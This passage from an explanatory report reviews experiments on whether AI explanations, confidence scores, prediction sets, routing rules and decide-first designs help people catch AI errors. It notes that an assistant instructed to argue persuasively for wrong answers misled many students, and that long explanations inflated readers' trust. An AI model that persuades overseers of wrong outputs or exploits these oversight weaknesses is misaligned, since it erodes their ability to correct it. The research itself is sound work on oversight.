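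The last difficulty is the age of the models tested. Bansal and colleagues' models date from before 2021, and GPT-4o, ChatGPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are well behind the leading models of late 2026. Age matters less for feature scores and heatmaps, which software still calculates in much the same way, than for written explanations, which depend directly on the model that writes them. The newest language model in these experiments produced the best result. Marusich and colleagues generated explanations with more recent models and found the texts similar enough that they didn't expect different behaviour, but they haven't tested those texts on people. A stronger model may write clearer arguments for right answers but also more convincing ones for wrong answers, so researchers will have to measure both effects again.

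## Do confidence scores improve overseers' decisions?

An overseer can read a confidence score quickly, accept outputs with high scores and check the rest more carefully. In experiments people do roughly this, but their decisions have seldom become more accurate. Students in Cohen and colleagues' LSAT study did no better with the AI's probabilities than with its answer alone, and in a pooled analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of showing confidence.

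### People trust high scores more

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker made 40 predictions, then chose between their own answer and a model's. Half the workers also saw how many times out of ten the model was right on similar people. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from each level of confidence between 50% and 100%.

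Workers who saw the scores chose the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. Those who saw no scores trusted it about equally at every level. So the scores did guide people's trust, but final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. (Nine more workers saw Shapley values instead of scores, and these didn't even guide trust.)

Zhang and colleagues had nine people in each version of the experiment, so they could have missed a modest gain. But they also found a good reason not to expect one. The model was right 75% of the time and the workers 65%, and the workers were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, including the lowest. The workers would therefore have done best by accepting every answer from the model, and knowing which answers were doubtful couldn't improve on that. A confidence score can help a person and an AI together beat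 the AI alone only if the person does better than the AI in some low-confidence cases.

A more recent experiment shows the effect of bad confidence scores. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 online participants each accepted or rejected eight loan applications. One group had no AI. The others saw a model's recommendation, its confidence and its 83% accuracy on test data, and most of them also saw an explanation. The results below are averages across the individual loans.

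| Recommendation | Confidence shown | Loans | Participants who followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | 2 | 88% |
| Right | Low | 3 | 57% |
| Wrong | High | 2 | 79% |
| Wrong | Low | 1 | 72% |

High confidence made participants significantly more likely to follow the model, and they found those decisions easier. But on these eight loans, the model was less accurate when its confidence was high. It was right on half of the high-confidence loans and three quarters of the low-confidence ones. Participants with the AI were right about 52% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the model alone.

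The low scores ran from 9% to 43%. These can't have been the chances that a yes-or-no recommendation was right, because anyone who saw "9%" should then have done the opposite. Cau and Spano calculated the scores from a measure of the model's uncertainty and acknowledge that the scores were uncalibrated, so the experiment is weak evidence about calibrated ones. It also had no group that saw the recommendation without a score, so it can't show whether hiding these scores would have been better. It shows that people will follow a high percentage even when it carries no useful information, which is a good reason for a bank to check its scores before displaying them.

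### Why a calibrated score can still mislead

Calibration alone doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people became more accurate when an AI appeared more confident than it was. If people give good advice too little weight, exaggerating its confidence can compensate. But it would also make an overseer more likely to accept the AI's advice when it was wrong.

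Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, identify a deeper problem that arises when the person has information the AI lacks. Suppose a radiologist reads the patient's notes before looking at the head CT tool's score. Patients who recently had head surgery are more likely to have a bleed, so the radiologist is more suspicious of their scans. The tool has no access to the notes, and it often misclassifies changes left by surgery as blood.

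| Radiologist's suspicion before seeing the score | Tool's score | Scans | Scans with a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 2,700 | 270 (10%) |
| Low | 70% | 300 | 240 (80%) |
| High | 10% | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| High | 70% | 100 | 40 (40%) |

The tool is perfectly calibrated, since 280 of the 2,800 scans it scores at 10% show a bleed, as do 280 of the 400 it scores at 70%. The radiologist's suspicion is also informative, because 25% of the scans they find suspicious show a bleed, compared with only 17% of the others. A sensible radiologist would treat both a high score and their own suspicion as evidence for a bleed. They would report a bleed whenever the tool gives 70%, which is correct for 280 of those 400 scans.

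A better rule is to report a bleed at 70% only if the radiologist was not suspicious beforehand. This gets 300 scans right, 240 in the low-suspicion group and 60 in the high-suspicion group. But hardly any radiologists would discover this rule, because they would have to treat their own suspicion as evidence against a bleed.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a decision-maker rational if more confidence in "yes", whether their own or the AI's, never makes them less likely to choose "yes". They prove that there are infinitely many situations like this one, where the AI is calibrated and the person's confidence is informative, but every rational rule in this sense is worse than the best rule. The problem disappears if the two kinds of confidence are aligned:

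Pr(yes | *h*, *b*) ≤ Pr(yes | *h*′, *b*′) whenever *h* ≤ *h*′ and *b* ≤ *b*′

Here *h* is the person's confidence in "yes" before seeing the score, and *b* is the AI's. The head CT example violates the condition because, at a score of 70%, the chance of a bleed falls from 80% to 40% as suspicion rises. If no violation is larger than α and all errors count equally, some rational rule still comes within 2.5α of the best possible accuracy. With α at 0.02, the loss is at most five percentage points. The theorem guarantees only that such a rule exists, so the person still has to find it.

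One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the score separately for each level of the person's own confidence. The tool would then show 80% instead of 70% when the radiologist had low suspicion, and 40% when suspicion was high. The radiologist would now get all 300 scans right by reporting a bleed whenever the score exceeds 50%. For this calibration, the radiologist has to record their suspicion before seeing the score, and the hospital needs enough past cases at each level of suspicion.

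The argument reduces everything the person knows to one number. A radiologist who knows that the tool performs poorly on patients who have had surgery can discount its scores for those patients without needing a realigned score.

### Has anyone tested alignment?

The 2023 paper reanalysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people who had received an AI's confidence scores for one of four tasks: dating paintings, detecting sarcasm, recognising cities and predicting income. People generally became more confident in an answer as the AI's confidence in it rose, whatever they had thought before. They outperformed the AI only at recognising cities, where alignment was best.

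Better alignment did not always bring people closer to the AI's performance. On the income prediction task, which had the worst alignment, people with AI advice had an AUROC of 79.9%, almost equal to the AI's 80.0%. On the paintings task, where alignment was much better, they had 82.0% against the AI's 86.7%. The four tasks also differed in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of alignment, and the paper called for an experiment that could.

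Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, ran an experiment with 703 participants and a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random, and said how confident they were. They then saw an AI's probability of red and could change their guess. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards the players saw. In the worst-aligned group, players tended to see too few red cards when the pile had more of them than the AI's probability implied.

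Alignment appeared to matter a lot in these three groups. Among players whose first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. But the groups also saw different cards, so differences in evidence may account for some of the gap.

A fourth group provides a cleaner test because its players saw cards chosen in the same way as in the worst-aligned group, but with scores recalibrated for each level of player confidence. Recalibration cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, and players made the best guess about two percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when a player's first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger gain from finer recalibration with more data. Until someone shows that, a hospital using this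 method would add a step to every scan for a gain of perhaps two percentage points, and that estimate comes from a card game.

### Percentages and expressions of doubt

Language models usually answer in prose with no percentage attached, so readers have to infer the model's confidence from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in them, and calls the difference the calibration gap. The paper also measures the discrimination gap, which is the difference in how well the model and its readers can tell right answers from wrong ones.

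Readers of the models' default explanations tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. This is a problem for overseers who read long reports, because they can easily mistake length for thoroughness. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. These results show what people believed about the answers, but not whether they caught the errors.

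In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers included first-person expressions of doubt, people agreed with it less often and were more accurate. The gain seemed to come from less overreliance, though some overreliance remained. Impersonal wording such as "it's not clear" had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

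That sensitivity to phrasing is a drawback of using words. Two radiologists may take "probably a bleed" to mean 60% and 90%, and a safety team can check the phrase against outcomes only if someone has decided which range of scores it stands for. Percentages are easy to check, although people also interpret the same percentage differently. A tool could show both, with a fixed phrase for each range of scores. Neither experiment compared words with percentages directly, so they don't show which would lead to better decisions.

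### Choosing from a prediction set

A conformal prediction set lists more possible answers when the model is less certain. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell et al., 2024) tested these sets in a randomised trial. People given them were more accurate than people given fixed-size sets with the same overall chance of containing the right answer. The gain therefore probably came from matching the length of the set to the difficulty of the case.

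In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024), a study with 2,751 participants, people did better when they had to choose an answer from the system's prediction set than when they could also choose one outside it.

The reason is much the same as for overriding an accurate AI. Suppose the sets contain the right type of haemorrhage for 90 of 100 scans. Letting a radiologist choose an answer outside the set can help only on the other 10. If they find the right answer on 4 of those, but also leave the set on 6 scans they would otherwise have got right, they get two fewer scans right than if they had to choose from the set.

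Restricting the choice is harder to justify when the person's job is oversight. On the 10 scans whose sets leave out the right type, a radiologist who must choose from the set has an error recovery rate of zero, even if the mistake is obvious. The restriction also fits badly with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that overseers be able to disregard an output. Adding a "none of these" option would restore that ability, but it would also allow some of the mistakes that the restriction prevents.

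### What feedback on past performance adds

People also judge an AI by its past accuracy. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* describes an earlier study in which a model's stated accuracy, and the accuracy people observed, affected their trust more than the confidence attached to each prediction. But people can observe accuracy only if they find out which answers were right.

In the third experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 420 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then got advice from an AI assistant on five of them. On the first four, the assistant argued for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with others. Only some students learned the right answer after each question. The fifth was a question the student had answered correctly,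 with an average confidence of 95%, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. For comparison, some students got only a one-line hint instead of a conversation.

| Students who gave up their right answer on the fifth question | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
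| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, students in the conversations were about as easy to mislead after the assistant had given four wrong answers as after four right ones, with no significant difference between the two. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the consistently wrong assistant as incorrect more often than the consistently right one. They still followed it 89% of the time on the last question, compared with 90% for the consistently right one. They had been unsure about that question, which made them easier to persuade.

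Feedback protected students from the bad assistant, but it didn't help them spot the good assistant's first mistake. Two thirds of the students who had seen the good assistant proved right four times then abandoned a correct answer they had been almost certain of. An overseer can use a track record to estimate how often a tool makes errors, but not to identify which outputs contain them. Feedback on a very accurate tool will mostly encourage overseers to accept its outputs, so they need other information to catch its errors.

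The assistant in this experiment was instructed to be as persuasive as possible, and ordinary AI errors don't usually come with such persuasive arguments. The one-line hints are closer to the output of a scan-reading tool. They misled far fewer people, but feedback had a similar effect when they were used. Feedback is also slower in practice than in the experiment. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid, so an overseer who depends on personal experience may spend a long time in the same position as the participants in the "no feedback" rows. An organisation that records outcomes can shorten the wait by reporting them to the people who made the decisions.

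### What public-sector rules ask for

Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions showed how much a confidence score can depend on the set-up, but formal rules rarely specify what a score has to achieve. Yorke also analysed 37 UK and EU documents that set expectations for AI in public services. In both the UK and the EU documents, organisations are expected to test their systems and have people review outputs when the stakes are high.

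UK guidance describes sending uncertain outputs to trained reviewers. It also recommends testing the triggers that send a case to a person, and checking whether non-technical staff can spot invented or off-topic answers. One framework gives an example standard in which reviewers find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, but largely lets providers choose those metrics and thresholds. The documents don't consistently recommend or require that organisations report how they decide which outputs go to review, or how the results change with the set-up.

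Yorke's own results show why this matters. The rule was to send every output with a score below 0.99 to a person.

| | Default set-up | Set-up with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of all outputs | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Outputs sent for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy of the outputs not sent | 83.6% | 68.7% |

Based on these figures, about two thirds of the errors would have reached a reviewer in the default set-up, but only about 2% with written reasoning. Two public bodies could use the same model and threshold, and both could truthfully state that people review the uncertain outputs, but reviewers at the one using written reasoning would see almost none of the mistakes. The study didn't include reviewers, so it doesn't show how many errors they would have corrected.

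Yorke suggests that public bodies keep a short assurance record listing the model version and set-up, the cases included in the test and those left out, the rule for sending outputs to review, and the person responsible for the assessment. Nobody has yet tested whether such records improve oversight. They would be more useful if they also included the share of known errors that the review rule sends to a person.

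## Which information helps overseers catch errors, and why?

Explanations and confidence scores often change how readily people accept an AI's answers but seldom help them pick out the wrong ones. The written arguments that helped students with LSAT questions are an exception. Researchers have proposed three reasons most explanations add so little: people can't use them to verify the answer, checking doesn't seem worth the effort, and some decisions leave little room for any explanation to help.

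### The effort of checking

Fok and Weld argued in 2023 that an explanation improves a decision only if it lets the person verify the AI's recommendation. For example, a hiring manager can compare a cited transcript line with the recording, but nothing on a loan application form can confirm a SHAP score of 0.40 for the applicant's debt.

This fits the finding that the LSAT arguments helped, while the explanations of whether a student would pass a course didn't. But an explanation can be easy to verify and still not help. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people could compare a highlighted phrase with the rest of a beer review almost immediately, but the highlights didn't make them more accurate. They spent only about 16 seconds on each review anyway, so the highlights couldn't save them much effort.

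According to Kornowicz's *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) explain overreliance by saying that people weigh the effort of engaging with a recommendation and its explanation against what they expect to gain from it. On this view, accepting the AI's answer without examining it can be a deliberate choice.

Suppose 5% of a tool's outputs are wrong and a ten-minute check catches half of the errors. The overseer then spends an average of 400 minutes per error caught, so skimming looks sensible. An explanation that cuts the check to two minutes reduces this to 80 minutes. Giving the overseer only doubtful outputs, 40% of which are wrong, reduces it to 50 minutes without any explanation. An organisation can therefore make each check quicker or choose more carefully which outputs to check.

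### Calculating the most an explanation could add

For some decisions, no explanation could help much, however carefully people used it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, show how to estimate the limit from past cases with known outcomes, before any user study. Let u(a, s) be the value of taking action *a* when the truth is *s*, and let *x* be all the information available about a case. Then

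R₀ = maxₐ E[ u(a, s) ]

R_X = E[ maxₐ E[ u(a, s) | x ] ]

Δ = R_X − R₀

R₀ is the best average result from doing the same thing in every case. R_X is the average for an ideal decision-maker, who knows exactly how the information relates to the truth and always takes the best action. The difference, Δ, is the most that using the information could add to the average result.

Guo and colleagues give the example of a physician deciding whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while not performing one scores 0.5 either way. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, they estimate Δ at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline.

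For example, suppose 40 of 100 patients have the disease. Doing no biopsies averages 0.50, and doing one on everybody averages 0.40, so R₀ is 0.50. If the records identify 30 patients, 27 of whom have the disease, doing biopsies only on those 30 averages (27 × 1 + 70 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.62, so Δ is 0.12.

Explanations don't appear in the formulas. Software computes them from the input and the prediction, and Guo and colleagues prove that they add nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. They help only because real people miss things. LIME scores, SHAP scores and similar past cases therefore all have this limit in the biopsy example. The similar cases conveyed more on their own than the LIME or SHAP scores, but all three fell well short of 0.12, so the physician would still have to get most of the information from the records and the X-ray.

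People also use some of the information without help. To allow for this, Guo and colleagues replace R₀ with the best average result that an ideal decision-maker could get from knowing only the unaided person's decision. They applied this to two older experiments:

- In a study of fake hotel reviews, unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the available value. LIME highlights then raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and similar reviews by 8.
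- In Bansal and colleagues' study of beer and book reviews, the explanations contained almost nothing useful that people weren't already using. Their effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 points.

Guo and colleagues say that their method would have predicted the second result, which is plausible, but they did the calculation after the result was known. With the hotel reviews, highlighting words at random raised accuracy by 7 points, so much of the benefit from LIME may have come from something other than its choice of words, perhaps from making people read more closely.

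People may fail to extract useful information from an explanation. In a simulated audit, a language model stood in for the human auditor and had to tell whether another model had learned from toxic comments. Three features from a sparse autoencoder held nearly all the information needed, but the auditor became only two points more accurate with three features and four points more accurate with five.

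Guo and colleagues dispute Fok and Weld's claim that explanations have to be verifiable. They seem right that verification is only one way to help, since a warning that the head CT tool does badly on post-operative scans is useful even though it doesn't verify any single output. But their method gives no weight to time, so an explanation that saves a radiologist eight minutes has no value in the formula unless someone includes those minutes in u.

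### Routing doubtful outputs to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) both selected which outputs people would check and helped them do the checking. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, took 1,918 sentences from answers that the company's Gemini models had given to users. Highly skilled raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the study tested how well an AI and ordinary online workers could match those labels.

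The AI split a sentence into its factual claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a rating. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common rating. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that rating, and was fairly well calibrated.

Routing by confidence means accepting the AI's high-confidence outputs and sending the rest to people. If the AI keeps a share *q* of the cases,

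accuracy = *q* × (AI's accuracy on the cases it keeps) + (1 − *q*) × (people's accuracy on the rest)

For routing to beat the AI alone, people need to be more accurate than the AI only on the cases they receive, not overall.

| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people taking the doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
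| AI, with people who saw evidence taking the doubtful sentences | 91.3% |

The 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower counted as doubtful. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority answer of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. The difference is about 30 right answers, which accounts for the rise in accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The scheme worked because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the doubtful sentences.

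A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone. The researchers chose 0.62 because it was among the best on the same sentences they used to report the result, so another organisation should expect a somewhat smaller gain. A higher threshold sends people more of the AI's errors, but also more sentences that the AI judges better than they do.

Routing leaves many errors unseen. The AI made about 236 mistakes, but only about 111 were among the 280 doubtful sentences sent to raters. The other 125 passed without review, so even perfect raters could have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. An organisation that relies on routing will have no record of these errors unless it also checks some high-confidence outputs.

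### Evidence without a verdict

The researchers then varied what people saw when they rated doubtful sentences. One group had no help. Eight groups saw different combinations of the AI's search results, selected quotations, reasoning, judgements and confidence. The last group saw a debate, made up of one AI-generated argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. Each of the ten groups had about 72 people, and nobody was in more than one group.

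The only help that significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences was showing people the search results and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. People given this help were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people without help. The groups differed mainly in their accuracy on sentences where the AI's verdict, whether shown or hidden, was wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
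|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and judgements | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |
| The same, with confidence as well | 84% | Significantly worse than no help |

(The two figures for people without help imply an average of about 67%, slightly below the reported 69.3%, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.)

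Adding the AI's reasoning and judgements helped people most when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, which cancelled out the benefit. People relied too much on the AI even though the interface warned them in several places that the summary and evidence could be misleading. Showing an overall verdict with a confidence score had a significant harmful effect, but showing the verdict alone did not. The debate and the search results without selected quotations made no significant difference, whether the AI was right or wrong. People may have ignored them, and the debate contained about twice as much text as the next longest display.

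Both the verifiability and cost-benefit accounts can explain why the quotations helped. People could search the web themselves, so the AI mainly saved them the work of finding relevant passages. The researchers guaranteed that each quotation came from the web page, so people didn't need to check that themselves. A verdict, by contrast, lets people skip the reading. The AI could also draw the wrong conclusion from sound quotations, and someone who saw only the quotations might still draw the right one.

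The best display depends on which cases people receive. Some forms of help that showed more of the AI's output did better than quotations alone on sentences where the AI was more confident. Following the AI's verdict is a good policy when the AI is nearly always right, but after routing, people mostly see cases where it is less reliable. A bank that tests explanations on all its loan applications could therefore choose the wrong one for the applications its officers review.

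### Why the help faded

Reaching 91.3% required several ratings per sentence from people who saw the evidence. The researchers opened this round to all previous participants, and 264 joined. Individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences was 75.1%, and majority voting raised accuracy to 84.5%. Some of the overall gain from 89.3% to 91.3% probably came from practice, because the unaided ratings behind the lower figure dated from the first round.

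A later round supports this suspicion. By then, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. Routing with these practised, unaided people reached 90.3%, even with fewer ratings per sentence to combine. So the evidence itself may have added only about one percentage point to the 91.3%.

In that later round, showing quotations no longer improved accuracy on the doubtful sentences. Showing the AI's full output, with its judgements and confidence, made people significantly less accurate than having no help. Jain and colleagues don't establish the cause, but practised raters had probably learned to find good evidence themselves. The AI's verdicts still misled them, and this reduced their accuracy more now that their own judgements were better.

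A display that helped an organisation's new staff may therefore be useless or harmful a few months later. The safety team would have to repeat the comparison from time to time, with a group that gets no help, and change the threshold as the staff and the AI improve.

### Arguments for and against each option

Tim Miller's "Evaluative AI" framework also withholds the AI's recommendation. The system gives evidence for and against each option, and the person decides which options to explore. The idea is that people will reason through the evidence if they have no recommendation to accept.

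Kornowicz tested part of it in an online experiment with 375 people in Germany. Each participant saw 20 facts about each of four individuals, such as age, education and working hours, and estimated the probability that the individual earned more than the median income. The AI's probability came from a simple statistical model, and the evidence came from the model's SHAP scores, shown as bar charts and text. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates.

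| What people saw | Brier score (lower is better) | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| AI's probability | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| AI's probability and the evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (Evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The model scored 0.178, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. The differences between the groups weren't statistically significant, so the Evaluative AI group's last place is not good evidence that the method does harm. But people who received evidence spent 10 to 16 seconds longer on each case than people without AI and did not perform measurably better.

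Superficial reading may be part of the reason. When people had to click to see the evidence, 63% opened both sides every time, and Kornowicz suggests that the others may not have thought it worth their time. Another possible explanation is that a SHAP score, unlike a quotation from a web page, gives people nothing to verify. It shows a fact they can already see and how strongly the model weighed it. The model was also only a little better than unaided people, which left little to gain.

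An earlier experiment by Le and colleagues found the opposite. People who saw evidence for several possible answers, without a recommendation, made better decisions and took no longer. They sorted houses into three price bands using six features, and some of the evidence was visible from the start. Kornowicz also describes a 2022 study by Gajos and Mamykina in which explanations without recommendations led to better decisions and more learning. The results so far suggest that withholding the recommendation can help, depending on what other information people see.

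### Explanations that cite specific evidence

Quiz tournaments with expert players provide a more natural test of what makes an explanation useful. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI systems. On one type of question, a team gave its own answer, then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, before giving its final answer.

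The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Picking one of the two AIs at random would have given 59.4%. Always knowing which AI to believe would have given only 77.6%, so the players contributed knowledge of their own. The question writers had targeted known weaknesses of AI systems, which made it easier for players to contribute than it would be in most workplaces.

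When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. In one case, one AI agreed with the players' answer with 95% confidence, while another gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players read both explanations, preferred the one that cited the question's text, and switched to the second AI's answer, which was correct.

The researchers didn't assign explanations at random, so an AI that understood a question may have both cited better clues and given better answers. They also found that people often judge explanations by the wrong features. Ratings of whether an explanation showed an understanding of the question predicted the AI's correctness with 76% accuracy, and ratings of the explanation's coherence did so with 72%. The players' choices tracked quotations and similarity of wording more closely. Use of evidence was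 the only feature among the best predictors of both the AI's correctness and the players' choices.

Simply adding quotations to explanations could therefore make wrong answers more convincing. The quotations have to be relevant to the answer, and the overseer has to check that they are. People in the DeepMind study had no verdict to accept, which may have made them more likely to check.

Confidence scores were a poor guide in the tournament. Teams that relied on them to choose an answer were right only 52.3% of the time, because different AIs used the scale differently. Agreement could also mislead teams, who usually kept a wrong answer when one AI repeated it and the other gave the right one. In the example above, the players resisted this kind of agreement because of the cited clue.

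### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another remedy is to change when people see the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) studied what they called cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves by requiring them to decide before seeing the advice, ask for it or wait for it. In Kornowicz's summary, receiving advice on request or after a delay reduced overreliance but didn't improve performance compared with an ordinary explained recommendation. Overreliance can fall without performance improving if people also reject more of the AI's right answers.

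Some medical evidence suggests that order matters. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI if they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. Explanations that came first had a particularly strong effect on physicians. But deferring less helps only if the AI is wrong often enough, or if physicians defer less mainly when it is wrong.

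Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 2026) tested whether deciding before seeing an AI's advice helps when the system malfunctions. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI that they were told had been 96% accurate in testing. Half saw the advice before listening. The others listened and recorded an answer first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

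The researchers secretly lowered the accuracy of the AI's advice from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, then 0% on the last ten. The accuracy of participants' final answers fell from 81% on the first ten to 58% on the last ten. Participants did worse than the AI at the start. Later they did better than the AI, but worse than the group that decided first had done in its unaided first answers.

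Deciding first didn't help overall. On the last ten recordings, participants who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Since all the advice was wrong and there were only two possible answers, these percentages are also error recovery rates. Whenever someone in the decide-first group changed an answer to match the AI, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

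One reason may be that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that decided first, participants' confidence in their first answers fell as the AI got worse, although those answers were no less accurate than before. Trust in the AI declined more slowly. Only 12.5% of participants mentioned the AI's decline unprompted, and 37.5% did when asked directly about changes.

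These results don't prove that deciding first is harmful. Each participant heard only ten recordings at each level of reliability, always in the same order, and the sound and picture no longer matched in the last ten. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports a trial in which 70 American physicians also worked in both orders. According to Bihorac, average reasoning scores were 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the physician did, but the difference wasn't significant.

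In that trial, when the AI had seen the physician's three diagnoses, its list included all of them in 48% of the exchanges examined. When the AI went first, the lists overlapped completely in only 3%. A physician who types in a diagnosis before asking for a second opinion may therefore get agreement that is only weak evidence that the diagnosis is right. A physician who goes first should record the diagnosis where the AI can't read it.

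The answers people give before seeing an AI's output may be more useful to a safety team than to the people themselves. Suppose radiologists are right on 75% of yes-or-no readings, and their errors are independent of the tool's. They will disagree with a 90% accurate tool on 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 30% of scans. If the tool's accuracy falls to 50%, they will disagree on 50%. A rise that large would be obvious in the hospital's records, even if most of the radiologists noticed nothing. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions at scale. This works only if the records include the first answers, because final answers changed to match the AI's would hide much of the disagreement.

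### Training overseers

In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, flawed advice lowered physicians' diagnostic reasoning scores even though they had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports that the course included what language models can do and how to write prompts. Physicians had 75 minutes for the six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% in each group did so.

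Flawed advice also lowered the accuracy of physicians' leading diagnoses from 90.5% to 76.1%. The advice contained errors in only three of the six cases. If advice on the other three had the same effect in both groups, reasoning scores fell by about 23 points on the flawed cases, twice the loss over all six. As Bihorac points out, everyone had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have done worse.

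There is better evidence for practice on the task itself. The fact-checkers in the DeepMind study became much more accurate over successive rounds without any lessons about AI, although some of the weaker ones may have dropped out. The quiz teams also learned to use their AIs better over the tournament, as their share of wrong final answers fell from 28% to 18% and they more often chose the right AI when the two disagreed. Unlike most loan officers, quiz players quickly find out which answers were right.

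The kind of help people get while learning may matter too. Bihorac describes a 2026 preprint by Fan and colleagues on fourth-year medical students in China. Some students could ask an AI for answers, some had an AI that only asked them to explain their reasoning, and some had no AI. A week after the AI tools were removed, 24.6% of the students who had started with the questioning AI solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could get answers and 9% of those without AI. These figures are rough because the test was a single case and the analysis included only 389 of the 496 students, but they suggest that an organisation can train overseers with AI without first giving them the answers.

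In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues then tested whether information about each output could help where the course had not been enough. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for the advice on each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families.

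Physicians who saw the traffic-light signal scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is one of the few positive results with trained professionals, and it fits the cost-benefit account because a red light shows physicians where checking is most likely to be worthwhile. The signal also came from other models, so it could be red even when ChatGPT's text sounded certain.

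The trial doesn't show which part of the display helped, since physicians saw either all of it or none. The errors may also have been unusually easy for other models to catch, because the researchers had inserted them deliberately and there was no reason to expect the three rating models to make the same ones. Language models do share some of the mistakes they make on their own, and the light could be green for those. A hospital would need to find out how often that happens on its own cases before letting its physicians rely on the colours.

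## What changes when the overseer supervises an AI agent?

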